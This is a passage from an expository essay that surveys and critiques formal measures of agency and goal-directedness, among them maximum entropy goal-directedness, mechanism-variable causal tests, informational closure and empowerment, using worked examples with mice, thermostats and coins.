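High scores are hard to get, however. A reader commenting on the post objects that a program can maximise a goal explicitly by searching through plans and choosing the best. Such a program needs only a search procedure, the goal, and a number that specifies how long to search. Because a short formula can specify an enormous number, a program not much longer than the goal can approximate an ideal maximiser. The minimum in Kosoy's formula is then small, so even a near-ideal maximiser gets a low score. This is the interpreter problem again, with the search procedure as the interpreter.

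Kosoy agrees that this is important and calls the version above only a toy model for that reason. A realistic version would use a measure of complexity that includes computing time. This seems more natural here than in the agents-and-devices test, because Kosoy compares policies that all have to do their own computing. A policy would score highly if achieving its goal took much more computation and description than stating the goal did. The definition would still need a rule for converting seconds of computing into bits, and different rules could rank two systems differently.

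Kosoy hopes that the formula can also identify a system's utility function. A policy with a very high score might fit essentially only one, whereas a rock has no canonical utility function. The post conjectured a precise form of this for ideal agents, but a reader soon found a counterexample. Changing the value of a strange position from −1 to −1.01 doesn't affect the strategy of a perfect go player who never reaches it, so the same strategy fits both utility functions. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it. The counterexample only slightly weakens the broader hope, since it concerns small differences in situations that the player avoids.

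### Compressing the world instead of the behaviour

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects the two ideas in a different way. Take any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes, choose a positive number α, and define a probability distribution

P(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Σ 2^(αu(x′)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x′. An ideal code based on P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, which equals a constant minus αu(x). Outcomes with more utility have shorter codes, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in this code.

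The thermostat from the first section has a utility of 1 when the heater suits the room and 0 when it doesn't. With α = 3, P gives these outcomes probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, so their codes take 0.17 and 3.17 bits. The average code length is 0.47 bits if the thermostat follows a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and 1.67 bits if it leaves the heater on. The difference of 1.2 bits is α times the difference in expected utility, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

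Wentworth also splits the expected code length into the entropy of the outcomes and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the outcomes' actual distribution is from P. If a system can't change the entropy, maximising expected utility means making the world resemble P as closely as possible. A builder who turns piles of timber into a house is, in this sense, making the world fit a model in which houses are likely.

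The equivalence is exact for finite sets of outcomes. But it concerns compressing the state of the world, while Dennett, Orseau and Kosoy all ask about the system's behaviour or policy. It also holds for every utility function, including one that rewards a stone for falling, so it can't distinguish agents from anything else. It is more useful for restating results about utility as results about information. Wentworth hopes it will lead to purely information-theoretic counterparts of the coherence theorems.

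Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, applies the idea of compression to researchers. When scientists attribute memory, goals or strategic reasoning to a system, Hallgren argues, they are choosing a compact model that suits what they want to predict. One of the examples is a slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system, that finds the shortest path between food sources in a maze. A control theorist can model the density ρᵢ of its material in tube i by

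dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ* is a set point and the sum runs over neighbouring tubes. The model attributes a goal to each tube but no memory or plan. A developmental biologist might treat regions of the cell as competent sub-agents that coordinate with each other, and a cognitive scientist might deny that the slime mould is an agent at all because it has no mental representation of its goals.

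Hallgren surveys six fields in this way and tabulates which features each needs. For example, control theory needs only the current state of a feedback loop, while cognitive science needs several kinds of memory. Hallgren presents the table as illustrative postulates drawn from literature reviews, so it doesn't establish that any field has found the shortest model for its purpose.

The survey helps explain why experts disagree about the same organism, and it fits Dennett's point that Jones and Brown can both profit from different patterns. Hallgren goes further and concludes that modelling something as an agent is "not discovery of inherent properties". The slime mould is a doubtful example of this conclusion. In Hallgren's description, the control theorist's model works best for familiar disturbances, and the biologist's does better when the slime mould meets a new kind of challenge. If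 the biologist's model keeps predicting such cases and the control theorist's simpler model keeps failing, we have learned something about the slime mould as well as about the biologist's interests.

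## How can goal-directedness be measured and told apart from luck?

A rock can seal a pipe perfectly by luck. Two related methods try to distinguish such luck from the pursuit of a goal. Both start from a causal model, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its causes. One method measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. The other changes the effects of the system's actions and checks whether the system then acts differently.

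### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call the first method maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a block of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time. Following Dennett, they ask how well the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behavior.

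That hypothesis doesn't yet predict anything definite about a mouse that makes mistakes. If it meant that the mouse always goes to the cheese, a single miss would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore derive a whole family of predictions from one goal:

1. Choose a utility function U, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain. For the mouse, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1.
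3. For each one, take the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
4. Pick the policy in this family that best predicts the system's real behaviour, and score how much better it predicts than guessing every action at random.

In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | inputs) − log (1/n_D) ) ],

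where π is the system's actual policy, the maximum runs over the policies π* in the family, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at decision D.

For a single decision, every policy in the family chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the expected utility of d given what the system observes. Setting β to 0 makes the choice random, and a larger β makes the best option more likely. With β = ln 2, the mouse's two options have weights of 2 and ½, so the probability of going to the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8, which matches the real mouse. The average log probability of its moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, and one that moves at random scores 0.

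A poor sense of smell wouldn't lower the score, because a mouse loses points only for making poor use of the information it gets. Suppose another mouse can't see the cheese, and its nose points to the correct side only 70% of the time. If it always follows its nose, it scores the full 0.69 even though it misses the cheese in 30% of trials, because it can't do better with the information it has.

### Scale, size and influence

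A measure of goal-directedness shouldn't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale. A simpler method than MEG would fix β at 1 and see how well the resulting policy predicts the behaviour. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability is then −0.13. If we double all the utilities, it rises to −0.018, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though its behaviour hasn't changed. MEG avoids this by using whichever β predicts the behaviour best. Doubling the utilities halves that β and leaves the prediction unchanged.

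MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG always lies between 0 and the sum of log n_D over all decisions, where n_D is the number of options at decision D. Acting at random scores 0, and always taking a uniquely best action scores the maximum. Problems with more decisions or more options therefore allow higher scores. A perfect choice between two options scores ln 2, which favours the goal over chance by only 2 to 1. Thirty moves with four options each can score up to 30 ln 4 = 41.6 nats. Someone moving at random would match that performance about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

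Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, because all policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random policy that attains it is random guessing. For example, a football fan cheering at the television scores 0 for the goal of their team winning.

Multiplying the utilities by a negative number doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 with respect to a utility function that rewards getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as hard to attribute to luck as consistent success. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. This seems worth doing, because the score otherwise doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from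 one that is afraid of it.

Beating chance is also an easier test than the one Dennett's lectern failed. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its MEG score is 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese but 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. "It always goes left" predicts its behaviour just as well without mentioning a goal. The agents-and-devices test would compare those two descriptions, whereas MEG compares the goal-based one only with chance.

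### When the goal is unknown

When an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is, MacDermott and colleagues choose some target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three functions, because the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer missing it, or not care. The target variables can include instructions as well as results. For example, a dog that fetches whichever of two toys its owner names would look random to someone who recorded only which toy it brought back.

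One of their theorems concerns goals that are means to other goals. Suppose a set of variables S blocks every path of influence or correlation between a system's decisions D and a later target T. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D),

so the system scores at least as high for S as for T. The proof turns any utility function over T into one over S, by giving each value of S the average utility of what follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the observer can make the same predictions from the earlier goal as from the later one. If a mouse can eat only by reaching a certain square, it must look at least as intent on reaching the square as on eating.

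MacDermott and colleagues call such things "pseudo-terminal goals", because the system behaves as if it wants them for their own sake. Using the theorem, someone who suspects that a system has plans for next week can look for evidence in what it brings about by tomorrow. However, the condition on S is strict. For example, a woman's umbrella affects whether she stays dry, but she wants it with her only when it rains. S would have to include the weather as well as the umbrella, because the weather affects both her decision and whether she gets wet.

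### Cliffs and wind

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They computed MEG for this reward function. They also searched for the utility function over squares that gave the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent the candidates.

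One experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, and measured the optimal policy's goal-directedness, in nats, each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is therefore weaker evidence that a policy aims at the goal. The other score hardly changes. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when others would do, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the reward it was optimised for.

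In the top row, the best function the search found scores less than the true reward. The true reward is also a function of the square, so the search must have missed it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm can get stuck and so gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

The other experiment added mistakes by having the agent take a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best function found fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both scores were close to 0 by the time ε reached 0.9.

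The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that acts optimally nine times out of ten, given that a perfect one can score over 37. This is probably because MEG assumes that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the agent in the experiment was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. A high β makes mistakes beside the cliff almost impossible, and a low β predicts too many mistakes elsewhere. Orseau and colleagues' agents make mistakes at a fixed rate, however serious the consequences, so their model would suit this agent much better. Real animals are probably more careful near cliffs, which favours MEG, but under either model the score depends on how the agent is assumed to make mistakes as well as on the goal.

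### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

The choice of target variables matters even more. If the target is the system's own actions, a trivial utility function that rewards whatever the system does gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target, rather than by penalising complicated goals. If the target also leaves out what the system is really optimising for, the score will be misleadingly low. An observer can't solve this by adding variables until the score stops rising. Adding a variable never lowers the score, because a utility function can ignore it, and adding the system's own actions would always take a deterministic policy to the maximum.

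Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition on odd cases, including a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid that has none. Every route is equally good, and therefore optimal. They conclude that the definition counts any system as directed at anything it cannot influence.

The zero-influence result largely answers this, since every mouse in the empty grid scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. This isn't a problem for MEG because it measures evidence, not how close a system comes to the best possible performance, and watching a mouse in an empty grid gives no evidence either way about whether it likes cheese.

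In the next case a stone replaces the mouse. A stone can't move, so its optimal and random behaviour are the same. If the model gives the stone only one option, its score is ln 1 = 0. But if the modeller lists "left", "right" and "stay" as options, the stone, which always stays, scores ln 3 = 1.1 nats for the goal of staying where it is. The zero-influence result doesn't apply, because in this model the choice affects where the stone ends up. The modeller therefore has to know beforehand which options a system really has.

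Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse scores 0 for reaching the black hole, because the proof of the zero-influence result requires only that all policies have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the result covers this case, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. If the target is instead the mouse's route, a mouse that always falls in from the left scores 0.69 for taking the left-hand route. They are right that the verdict depends on how we describe the situation, but that is because it depends on which target we choose, not because the proof has a gap.

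Real agents also respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or can't smell it. MEG can treat the rival as part of the environment if the rival follows a fixed rule. If both mice keep adjusting to each other, the modeller needs game theory, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

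One hard question for MEG is how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. If she only meets weak opponents and beats them quickly by a wide margin, her results don't show which goal she has. The same problem arose in CliffWorld, where the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares predicted the policy better than the goal the policy was optimised for. To tell two such goals apart, an observer needs to see the agent in situations where the goals require different actions.

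### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues make changed situations part of the definition. For them, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They too use a mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. Here it can't see the cheese, which is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Its chances of getting the cheese are

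going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these numbers swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. They also swap if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. If both happen, going right is best again.

In the original grid, a clockwork toy that always rolls right does as well as the mouse. Both have a MEG of 0.69 nats with respect to the cheese, because both always take the single best action. A toy that always rolled left would also score 0.69, unless we made its score negative for doing worse than chance. When the cheese moves, the mouse starts going left and the toy doesn't, so only the mouse is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

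To state this precisely, they add a **mechanism variable** for every ordinary variable in the model, which sets how that ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Their mechanism variables are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each place.

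An experimenter can pick the mouse up in the middle of one trial and put it on the left, which changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. She can also change a mechanism by altering the ice for a long series of trials, and then record which way the mouse goes once it has got used to the new ice. The definition concerns how the mouse's rule responds to changes in mechanisms.

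Kenton and colleagues use "policy" more narrowly than it has been used so far, to mean the rule the mouse follows within a single trial. If the policy included the mouse's responses to everything it has experienced, it would include learning, and a mouse that learned from the new ice would not have changed its policy. Their definition therefore requires a way to divide a system's life into trials.

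### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm for discovering which variables are decisions and which are goals:

1. Take each pair of variables, mechanisms included. Hold everything else fixed, vary one, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, cut off all further effects of the ordinary variable whose mechanism is being varied. If the response continues, the system may care about that variable for its own sake.
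3. Restore those effects, and cut off the effects of the responding variable instead. If the response now stops, it was happening because of what the variable brings about.
4. Call an arrow "terminal" if it passes both tests. A terminal arrow leads from the mechanism of a goal to the mechanism of a decision.

The mouse's decision rule responds to the odds for where the cheese is. The arrow for this response is terminal, since getting the cheese has no further effects in the model and the mouse stops adapting if its choices no longer affect its position. The rule also responds to the ice, but that response stops if we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The algorithm therefore classifies position as a means and cheese as the goal. The theorem about pseudo-terminal goals shows that MEG can't make this distinction from ordinary behaviour.

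The third step excludes systems that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to the supposed goal. For example, loose stones might wash down a pipe until one gets stuck. A wider pipe catches a bigger stone, so the size of the stuck stone responds to the pipe's width. But it would respond in the same way if a pump kept the flow constant whatever got stuck, so the response doesn't depend on the stone stopping the water. The single rock from the last section fails at the first step.

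Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct decisions, goals and agents, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, must not switch between equally good rules for no reason, and must not share goals. If a robot and a person both want to satisfy the person's preferences, for example, the algorithm merges them into one agent. The experimenter must also be able to freely change how each variable depends on its causes.

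Few real systems allow such experiments. Tom Everitt, a co-author, says in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post summarising the work that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thinks the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which gives claims about agency a definite meaning.

### The thermostat and the people who made it

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, do adapt, so that larger system is an agent.

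They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. After training, engineers usually freeze the program's policy. If the effects of its actions then change, the frozen policy doesn't adapt, so in general it isn't an agent. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because training it again in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. The same reasoning applies to the rock if a plumber chose it to fit the pipe, because she would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe.

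| System | On its own | With the process that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that washed into a pipe | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Rock that a plumber chose | Not an agent | Agent |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Agent |
| Frozen policy | Usually not an agent | Agent |

The right-hand column doesn't mean that considering the thermostat's history makes it an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the norm it serves belongs to somebody else, and Kenton and colleagues' analysis supports this by attributing the adaptation to the designers. Roman Leventov objects in the same discussion that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a thermostat plus its creation process is a very odd one. His objection is fair as a point about the word "agent", but the larger system still helps explain why the thermostat suits its job so well, which was the question from the lucky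 rock example.

Behaviour shaped by natural selection is harder to classify. In the comments on the summary by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that fights for its colony needs a representation of wanting to save its queen. Everitt replies that the reflex would be different if people had evolved in a different world, so it reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", and says the same of the ant. Everitt proposes reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without being redesigned or evolving further, which would include humans but probably not the ant.

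The proposal needs an account of how fast a system must adapt to count as an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in *Agency from a causal perspective*. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does after adapting, and which changes in its surroundings and goals it can cope with. These measures capture differences that a yes-or-no definition misses.

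Including the creation process also makes the result depend on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer and a factory that builds it. The thermometer's readings can be correct or incorrect. When the model contains the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the algorithm identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If she leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each description is sensible, but labelling the thermometer as the decision does not show that it decides anything.

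### Prediction or adaptation?

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the conditions an observer has chosen to study, so a small change in a policy can greatly change its score. If two policies differ only in their first move, but that move sends one to a part of the environment where its behaviour looks purposeful and the other to a part where it looks random, their scores can be arbitrarily far apart. MacDermott and colleagues also say that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well just because it happens to correlate with the real one in the conditions tested.

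Kenton and colleagues' test is better at exposing that kind of coincidence, but a system fails it if it already behaves well under many conditions without changing its rule. For example, a frozen policy that has learned to go wherever it sees the cheese succeeds on the left and on the right, and would succeed in places where nobody trained it. But because its rule stays the same when someone moves the cheese, it doesn't adapt in the required sense. Failing a rigid machine may be acceptable, but it is harder to justify failing a system that reads a warning about the ice and works out what to do, merely because a fixed rule governs how it reads and reasons.

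In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues argue that the difference between these cases is partly one of labelling. In their own mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves. If the modeller treats the cheese's position as an ordinary variable, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds no agent. If the modeller labels the position a mechanism, the mouse's response counts as a change of policy and the algorithm finds an agent, although the causes and effects are the same in both models. Everitt responds to this sort of worry by arguing that repeated trials supply a natural division between ordinary variables and mechanisms. A program that learns which slot machine to play changes its rule in later rounds because of what it won in earlier ones. Merging the rounds produces an arrow from the machines' odds to the program's rule, even though no one labelled the odds a mechanism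 in advance.

That works when the rounds are separate and learning happens between them. Leventov points out that people can change their whole approach after a single event, sometimes in the middle of a task. There may be no natural way to separate their ordinary decisions from changes of policy.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by computing MEG under interventions. In the icy grid, suppose an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the right in half of the series of trials and mostly on the left in the other half, and gives the mouse time to learn which. If she treats the current odds as something the mouse can respond to, a mouse that always adapts scores 0.69 nats for getting the cheese. The clockwork toy goes to the likelier side in only half of the series and scores 0. The combined test gives a graded result, needs no separate class of mechanism variables,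 and distinguishes the toy from the adaptive mouse, which the original version of MEG did not.

Even with such experiments, a system's goal is hard to identify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design the environments, and the agent maximises perfectly and keeps the same goal in every new environment. An experimenter with a real mouse can make only a limited set of changes and give the mouse limited time to adapt. How long she waits also affects what she measures. If she reverses a thermostat's heater and waits an hour, the thermostat will fail. If she waits until the manufacturer releases a new model that works, she will have measured the manufacturer's ability to adapt rather than the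 thermostat's.

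## Can agency be detected from information flow alone?

To measure goal-directedness, an observer has to propose a goal, or at least some variables that a goal might concern, which is hard to do for an unfamiliar form of life. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) imagine visitors to another planet who want to identify its living individuals while knowing almost nothing about them. The visitors could record many quantities over time and work out which carry information about which others. Several accounts of agency, and of the individuality that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, start from records like these without attributing beliefs or goals to anything.

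### Autonomy and closure

Let S be the present state of a system, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues use three quantities:

A* = I(S′; S)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

A* is the information that the system's present state carries about its next one. The bar means "given", so nC is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state. If nC is 0, the system is "informationally closed". A is what the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment's. The quantities are related by

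A* + nC = A + I(S′; E),

because each side is the total information that S and E together carry about S′.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues proposed both A and A* in earlier work as measures of autonomy. *Autonomy* (2008) recommends A for a system that can't influence its environment and A* for one that fully controls it. If the system and its environment influence each other, the correlations alone don't show which of them is responsible.

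Some one-bit systems show how the measures behave. A coin glued to a table keeps showing the same side. A weathervane points north or south, whichever way the wind blew a moment ago. A lamp toggles between on and off whenever someone presses its button (an exclusive-or rule). In the first three rows of the table, S and E are independent and each value is equally likely. For the coin, this means considering many glued coins, half of them heads up.

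| System | A* | nC | A | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glued coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weathervane, random wind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp with a button | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weathervane, persistent wind | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Glued coin that matches a glued neighbour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The glued coin gets the highest possible A* for a one-bit system, although it does nothing. The lamp gets the highest possible A, because its state and the button together determine its next state, but neither alone helps predict it. Krakauer and colleagues call A* "organismal" individuality and A "colonial" individuality, which they associate with microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

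The weathervane's score depends on the weather. If the wind keeps its direction 90% of the time from one step to the next, the weathervane's present position predicts its next one fairly well, and A* rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, even though the weathervane itself works exactly as before. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the 2014 paper, reports the same effect in simulations of a two-state system. When the environment kept its state about 98% of the time, systems that followed it closely had a high A* and a low nC. The paper describes the information from the environment as having become internal to the system, but a system can get these scores just by copying something that changes slowly.

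The difference A* − A, which equals I(S′; E) − nC, is called non-trivial informational closure. It is high when a system shares information with its environment but gains little new information from it. A plant with an internal clock that keeps time with day and night would score 1 bit, because its state already predicts whether there will be daylight. Biehl and Kanai (2020) recall in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* that Bertschinger's group hoped this quantity could capture modelling, whatever form the model takes inside the system.

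But a coin glued down to match its glued neighbour also scores 1 bit. It shares information with its environment and gains no new information from it, though only because neither coin ever changes. According to the 2014 paper, the score should also be high when a system and its environment combine in complex, synergistic ways, as in a community of organisms. In the formula, however, synergy lowers the score, so the lamp, a pure case of synergy, scores −1. The 2020 version corrects this by defining the quantity as shared information minus synergistic information.

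### Finding an individual's boundary

The measures described so far take the boundary between system and environment as given, but Krakauer and colleagues also want to use them to find that boundary. The search is large, because *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that an observer can divide n variables into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. For 20 variables, that is over a million ways.

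Krakauer and colleagues propose starting with a small system and adding variables to it. If a variable raises the system's individuality and lowers nC, it probably belongs in the system. In their example, adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system makes the animal much easier to predict, but adding a second animal's limbs doesn't.

A and A* never fall when the system grows. Two unrelated glued coins have an A* of 2 bits, and a hundred have 100. Requiring nC to fall as well would exclude the second coin, because nC was already 0 for the first. But it wouldn't exclude the wind from the weathervane's system, because adding the wind in the table's fourth row raises A* from 0.53 to 1 and lowers nC from 0.47 to 0.

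Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a precise boundary requires a penalty on size, but they don't specify one. A large penalty would divide an ant colony into individual ants, while a small one might count the nest as part of the colony. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to model ecosystems. It looks for groups of species that predict their own future better than any of their parts do, and whose predictions get worse when another species is added. Adding a species can never lower A*, so the score has to correct for size in some way.

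Biehl instead objects that the theory represents an individual by the same set of variables at all times and in every possible history. This suits a robot with fixed parts better than a glider.

A record of what happened may also be insufficient, however one analyses it. If two glued coins always match, the record is the same whether each coin stays as it is or one copies the other. Someone has to turn one over to find out. The 2008 paper offers a "causal" version of its autonomy measure for cases where the observer already knows how system and environment interact.

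Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proves the general point with two artificial worlds that no measure of their undisturbed histories can tell apart. Each world is made of cells that hold two bits. In one world, every bit keeps its value. In the other, the first bit of each cell stays put and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. Both worlds start with two copies of the same pattern in the first bits and a 0 in the second bit of every cell. Their histories are identical, because moving a row of zeros changes nothing. But if someone alters the second bits in the left-hand copy, the change eventually reaches the right-hand copy only in the world where those bits move.

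Doubrovinski also proves that knowing which interventions have *some* effect isn't enough. A pattern may pass on every detail of a change or only one bit per cell, and an observer who records only whether anything changed can't tell these cases apart. His definition therefore measures how much information about an intervention arrives.

A perfect method for finding individuals still wouldn't identify agents. Krakauer and colleagues don't claim that it would, and they expect their measure of environmental influence to detect vortices in fluids. They say that distinguishing living things from other persistent patterns also requires an account of how individuals correct errors and keep themselves stable. A* measures only persistence, not whether something persists because it repairs itself, as a cell does, or because nobody has pried it loose, as with the coin.

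### Empowerment

An agent also has to be able to affect something. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this ability called empowerment. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, gives the formula. If C is a sequence of n actions and X is what the system's sensors register afterwards, then

empowerment = max I(C; X) = max [ H(X) − H(X | C) ],

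where the maximum runs over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. Empowerment is high when a system can bring about many different inputs and each sequence of actions has a predictable result.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor of five squares, can sense which square it is on, and can step left, step right or stay. From the middle square, one action can take it to any of three squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. At the end of the corridor, it can only stay or step away from the wall, which gives 1 bit. With two actions from the middle, it can reach all five squares, which gives 2.32 bits. Unreliable movement lowers empowerment. If a robot can only choose left or right, and moves the opposite way a quarter of the time, its empowerment is 0.19 bits.

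Empowerment is a maximum over the ways the robot could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on which actions the robot actually takes. At a given position, a robot that never moves has the same empowerment as one that patrols the corridor, provided it could have moved. This avoids the problem of the animal that sits still throughout the recording, but empowerment then measures the opportunity to act, which depends on the robot's surroundings. Standing next to a wall lowers the robot's score by a third.

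The formula also assumes that someone has already identified the actions. A wall switch with a light sensor has 1 bit of empowerment over its lamp if we count the switch's position as its own action, but none if we attribute the action to the person who flips it. The same problem arose with the stone in the last section, when a modeller listed "left" and "right" among its options.

One could instead require an agent to *seek* empowerment, for example by moving away from walls. Kapelko's definition of agency includes this drive, which an agent balances against curiosity. The proposal goes beyond information flow, though, because a system that seeks empowerment has a goal, which an observer could test for with the methods of the last section. Kapelko concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

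### Choice, effect and asymmetry

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, go further and propose a complete test for agency. Here S is the information a system uses to act, C its action and S′ the state that results. The system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Choice: H(C | S) > 0, so its state doesn't fully determine its action.
- Effect: I(C; S′ | S) > 0, so its action makes a difference to what happens next.
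- Predictive asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′ | S, C) − H(S, C | S′) isn't zero, so predicting the result from the state and action leaves a different amount of uncertainty from inferring the state and action from the result.

They also calculate "bi-predictability", P, which is I(S, C; S′) divided by H(S) + H(C) + H(S′). It can't exceed 0.5.

Hafez and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, as a system without actions. Its motion is often chaotic. Across 600 simulations, P averaged between 0.47 and 0.48, and ΔH was almost exactly 0. As agents, they used programs that had learned to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. These had a P of 0.33 and a ΔH of −0.56. They conclude that the asymmetry separates agents from passive physical systems, and report that conversations between language models show it too.

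But the asymmetry adds very little to the choice condition. Expanding the two terms gives

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, C) = H(S′) − H(S) − H(C | S).

When a system runs steadily, its states are about as varied at one step as at the next, so H(S′) and H(S) cancel and ΔH equals −H(C | S). The pendulum has no action variable, so its ΔH had to be close to 0. If the variety of the runner's states also stayed constant, its ΔH means that the runner's state left about 0.56 bits of its action undetermined, which repeats the choice condition.

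That makes the choice condition crucial, and noise can satisfy it. Suppose the button for the lamp in the table is pressed at random half the time by a Geiger counter inside the lamp's casing, instead of by a person. If we count the press as the lamp's action, then H(C | S) is 1 bit, the effect is 1 bit, ΔH is −1, and P is 1/3, about the same as the runner's, so the lamp passes the whole test. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position fails, however well it plays, because its state fully determines its move.

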